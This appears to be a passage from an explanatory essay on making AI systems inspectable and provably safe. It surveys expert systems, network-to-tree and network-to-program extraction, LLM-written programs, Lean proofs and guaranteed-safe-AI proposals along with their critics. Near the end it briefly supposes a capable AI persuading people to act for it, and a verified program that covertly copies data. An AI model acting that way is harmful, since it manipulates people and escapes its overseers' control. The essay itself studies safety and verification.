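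AT&T later took a different approach to a similar task, as Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. Their system, PROSE, configured telephone equipment, and some of the products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Most of its knowledge described what a valid product looks like instead of what to do next. One type of shelf, for example, has seven slots that two kinds of circuit pack share, which gives the constraint

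packs of the first kind ≤ 7 − packs of the second kind

The language for writing such statements had no general way to say "or" or "not", which limited what engineers could express but let the software check the knowledge for contradictions. Wright and colleagues, describing their own product, report that product experts could understand the statements with a little help and that the system was easier to keep up to date. If they are right, structure affects readability in hand-written systems too.

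### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

XCON needed knowledge only about computer components. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that other programs lacked. Each statement in Cyc is easy to read. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. It reports that the team had by then put a person-century of work into the project and written about a million such statements.

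Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that Cyc never reached that point, even after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work had brought it to about 30 million statements. Reading them all at one every ten seconds, without a break, would take a person more than nine years.

Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version meant to find patients who matched a doctor's query and show the chain of reasoning behind each match. Another version flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. An investigator can see that inference and decide whether it is good enough. A language model might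 make the same guess without a reliable record of its reasoning.

Cyc can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and 1a3orn, because it never came close to predicting text as well as a language model. It shows only that writing rules by hand did not produce that ability. Liu adds that the company behind Cyc was so secretive that there is no evidence of general intelligence to examine. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that models designed to be transparent also typically lacked the power for complex language tasks. No one has yet built a readable system with a language model's abilities, so 1a3orn's prediction remains untested.

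A weaker form of Yudkowsky's wish may be easier to satisfy. People might accept being unable to read a system's knowledge if they could read its goals and its procedure for choosing actions. AXIOM, the game-playing system, has this kind of structure, but nobody has shown that the approach extends from simple arcade games to language.

Yang proposes making a few points inside the system readable and leaving the rest to networks. In customer service, for example, a network might work out how much to refund and write the amount in a labelled slot. A person or program could then check the amount before the company paid it, and would catch a $5,000 refund for a $50 order even if nobody knew why the network had suggested it.

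### Training a decision tree to copy a network

Another option is to remove the network from the final system. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's *policy*, the function that chooses an action in each situation. The network learns the task first because gradient training is good at learning such tasks. The tree then replaces it because trees are easier to verify.

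Training a tree only to copy the network's choices works badly, because a small mistake can put the tree in a situation that the network never encountered. The tree has no example to follow there and will probably make another mistake. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the situations it reaches, adds the network's choice in each one to the training examples, and trains a new tree on the enlarged set. It repeats this several times and keeps the best tree.

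VIPER also uses the network's estimates of how well each action will turn out. These determine how much each situation matters:

importance = value of the best action − value of the worst action

Suppose the network is playing Pong and the ball is far away, so the three possible moves have values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The importance is the gap between the best and worst moves, which is 0.01. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, moving up might be worth 0.90 and moving down −1.00, so the importance is 1.90. VIPER samples the second situation 190 times as often as the first when it trains the tree, so a small tree can use its limited number of questions on the moments that decide the game.

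A decision tree takes the same action for every input that reaches a given leaf, which makes it much easier for a verifier to calculate what happens next. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a cart. For a third tree, which played Atari's Pong, they calculated how large an error in its inputs could be without changing its move. All three trees scored as well as the networks they were trained to copy.

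These are strong results for small control tasks, but the trees received positions and speeds as inputs, not pixels. If a network first had to work out those positions from an image, the proof about the tree would depend on that unverified network.

### Turning a network into a program

In 2024, Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues introduced MIPS, a method meant to recover the algorithm a network has learned and write it in Python. They applied it to small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a few numbers as memory.

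Adding binary numbers shows how it works. The network reads one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right. Suppose that one number in its memory is always close to 0.1 or close to 1.3. MIPS replaces these with the values 0 and 1, which turns the memory into a single bit, c. It then tabulates what the network does for all eight combinations of c and the two digits a and b, and looks for the shortest formulas that fit:

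output = a XOR b XOR c

new c = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, and otherwise 0

In the formulas, c is recognisable as the digit carried when adding on paper, so nobody had to look for the carry in the weights. For 3 + 1, or 011 + 001 in binary, the formulas give the digits 0, 0 and 1 from right to left, which is 100, or 4.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that such networks could learn, and it produced a correct program for 32. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, for a combined total of 43. The comparison is out of date because later language models write code much better than GPT-4 did, but MIPS has the advantage of not needing human-written programs to learn from.

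The method depends on the network's memory falling into neat clusters. Programmers could also write short programs for most of these tasks themselves. The experiment therefore shows that automatic extraction can work, but it doesn't show that the tasks only large networks can do have algorithms short enough to extract.

### Language models that write programs

A language model can write a small inspectable model directly, without extraction. In 2025 Wolfgang Lehrach, Kevin Murphy and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in ordinary English and a few recorded games. Gemini wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, calculated the result of each and detected when the game was over. The recorded games served as tests, and Gemini had to correct the program if it didn't match a recording. A standard search algorithm then used the program to look ahead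 and choose moves.

The researchers tried ten board and card games, including four they had invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. In nine of the ten, the program and the search algorithm played at least as well as Gemini did when it chose its moves directly. A person can also check the program against the rulebook, which is useful because a few recorded games test only the rules that happened to come up. A program for chess could match five recordings perfectly and still be wrong about *en passant*, a rare type of pawn capture.

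Other researchers have used this approach without a rulebook. PoE-World, which Wasu Piriyakulkij, Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from a short demonstration of an Atari game. A language model writes many small programs, each predicting one kind of effect, such as a ball bouncing off a paddle. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

probability of an outcome ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × …

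Here each p is the probability one program assigns to the outcome, and each w is a learned weight for how much to trust that program. For example, if one program with a weight of 1 assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bounce, and another with a weight of 0.5 assigns 0.2, then raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40 for a bounce and 0.1 × √0.8 = 0.09 for no bounce. Dividing 0.40 by the sum of the two products gives a combined probability of a bounce of about 82%.

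The researchers used the resulting models to plan in Pong and in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to learn by trial and error. The models also worked on levels that were not in the demonstration. Each small program is readable, but the prediction depends on how the weights combine the programs, so a large collection could become as hard to follow as the weighted rule sets described earlier.

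In 2026 Xinghua Lou and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had a language model write the policy itself. They had observed that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. Given feedback from the games, the same model wrote programs that blocked every illegal move in tests on 145 text-based games. For 16 one-player games it also wrote programs that chose the moves. These programs earned a higher average reward than two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and ran without any language model.

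Lou and colleagues' result is perhaps the closest anyone has come to replacing a large network with an inspectable program on tasks where the network could also compete. The program blocked every illegal move in tests, but that doesn't prove it always will. The games also have clear rules and scores, which gave the model quick feedback on each version of its program. A company can't get such clear feedback on whether its chatbot gave a grieving customer good advice.

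### Proofs written by language models

Mathematics has a stricter test than a game score. Lean is a programming language in which people can write both a theorem and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a person wrote it or a language model that nobody understands.

The largest public trial of this idea so far is OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still have to read those arguments. When a result has a Lean proof, they can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

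That question still needs care. In Lean's ordinary counting numbers, for instance, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose that a programmer uses these numbers for bank balances and asks for a proof that

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

Lean accepts a one-line proof that covers every possible withdrawal, even one of $1 million from an account holding $10. The proof is correct, but it doesn't address overdrafts because the statement assumes they can't happen. A reader who knows how Lean defines subtraction will notice this in a single line, which is far easier than checking a long proof by hand. A theorem that depends on hundreds of new definitions would take much longer to check.

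### A proof about the product does not cover the network

A proof about a tree, a program or a theorem does not apply to the network that produced it. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, but the network it copied might still lose from some starting position that neither met during training.

To extend the guarantee to the network, someone would have to prove that the network and the inspectable model always choose the same action. Because this is a claim about the network, proving it involves the same difficulties as other network verification. The same applies to MIPS, whose program agrees with the network on every sequence tested, but longer sequences exist.

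The gap is even wider for language models, because they write many different things. If a model correctly proves a theorem about prime numbers, that doesn't make it more likely to describe its own reasoning honestly or to write a safe program next. A checked program may also do things its specification doesn't mention. A sorting program could return every list in the right order and also send a copy to someone else, and a proof that it sorts correctly would still be valid.

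In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky makes a broader objection to relying on the outputs of a very capable system. He argues that people can't foresee all the consequences of its plans, because nobody fully understands the world in which they take effect. He thinks a system whose plans people could fully foresee would have to be much weaker than humans at the task. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a machine can easily check even a proof that is far beyond its readers' ability to find. A plan to redesign a power grid could be checked this way only if someone could state mathematically both how the grid behaves and what must not happen to it.

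### Proposals for AI with formal guarantees

Some researchers think inspectable models can do the work of large networks. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI only when a proof shows that it meets people's requirements. They would use AI to extract what a trained network has learned as ordinary code, as MIPS does, and then to find a proof that the code meets the specification. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely difficult, so people would have to trust only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware, with chips that run software only if it comes with a valid proof. They call their approach the only path to advanced AI that is guaranteed to be safe and under control.

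David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

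The guarantee can be a probability, such as

probability of an unacceptable effect, according to the world model ≤ one in a million

This framework doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system works, so the system could be an ordinary network inside a verified safety filter. For example, a network might propose settings for a chemical plant, and the filter might pass on only those that provably keep the pressure below a limit. People would need to understand the filter and the model of the plant, both of which could be much smaller than the network. The hard part becomes writing the world model and the specification, and earlier examples showed how hard a specification can be to write even when the physics is simple.

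### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of everything it might do in a human body. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

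Even perfect rules would need accurate data about the starting conditions. If small differences in a system double every second, a one-millimetre measurement error grows to more than a kilometre after 20 seconds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A proof that covers every starting point within that millimetre will soon have to allow for almost any outcome. Dickson also points out that machines wear out and people tamper with them, so a guarantee about a physical device would need repeated inspections to remain valid.

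A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, and that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes disaster possible. In the worst case the total risk is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 1%

which is ten thousand times the proven figure. Improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change the total. What would change it is a better world model, and no proof can show that a world model is right.

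Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued in a 2025 reply to critics that the framework's supporters need only a model that is good enough for a particular task, not a perfect model of everything. Engineers already work this way when they calculate whether a bridge will hold and then add a margin for what they have left out. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow the world model to be uncertain. For example, it can include a range of one to three seconds for a pump's response time instead of exactly two, and the proof must then hold for the whole range. They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If the pump takes four seconds, the model is wrong, and a simple backup controller can take over.

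These replies are convincing for chemical plants and aircraft, which have known physics and some safe state to return to. However, allowing for a wider range of possibilities makes a proof harder to find, as it did for the cart and pole in the ARCH-COMP competition. The replies are weaker for the dangers Yudkowsky has in mind, such as a system that persuades people to act for it. Nobody has a model of human responses with margins narrow enough to prove anything useful, and there may be no safe state to return to once someone has acted.

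Later progress has mostly been in writing proofs. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and had existing language models write programs, along with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in a system for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would make proofs much easier to produce.

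It doesn't answer Dickson, because the specifications in that collection define what a program must compute, such as a sorted version of a list, so the proofs need no model of the outside world. Dalrymple's own programme, Safeguarded AI, was meant to fill that gap by developing mathematical languages for world models and testing the approach on practical problems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, committed £59 million to it. A convincing demonstration would be a system that does useful physical work and, for years, stays within limits proved using its world model, in conditions its designers didn't choose.
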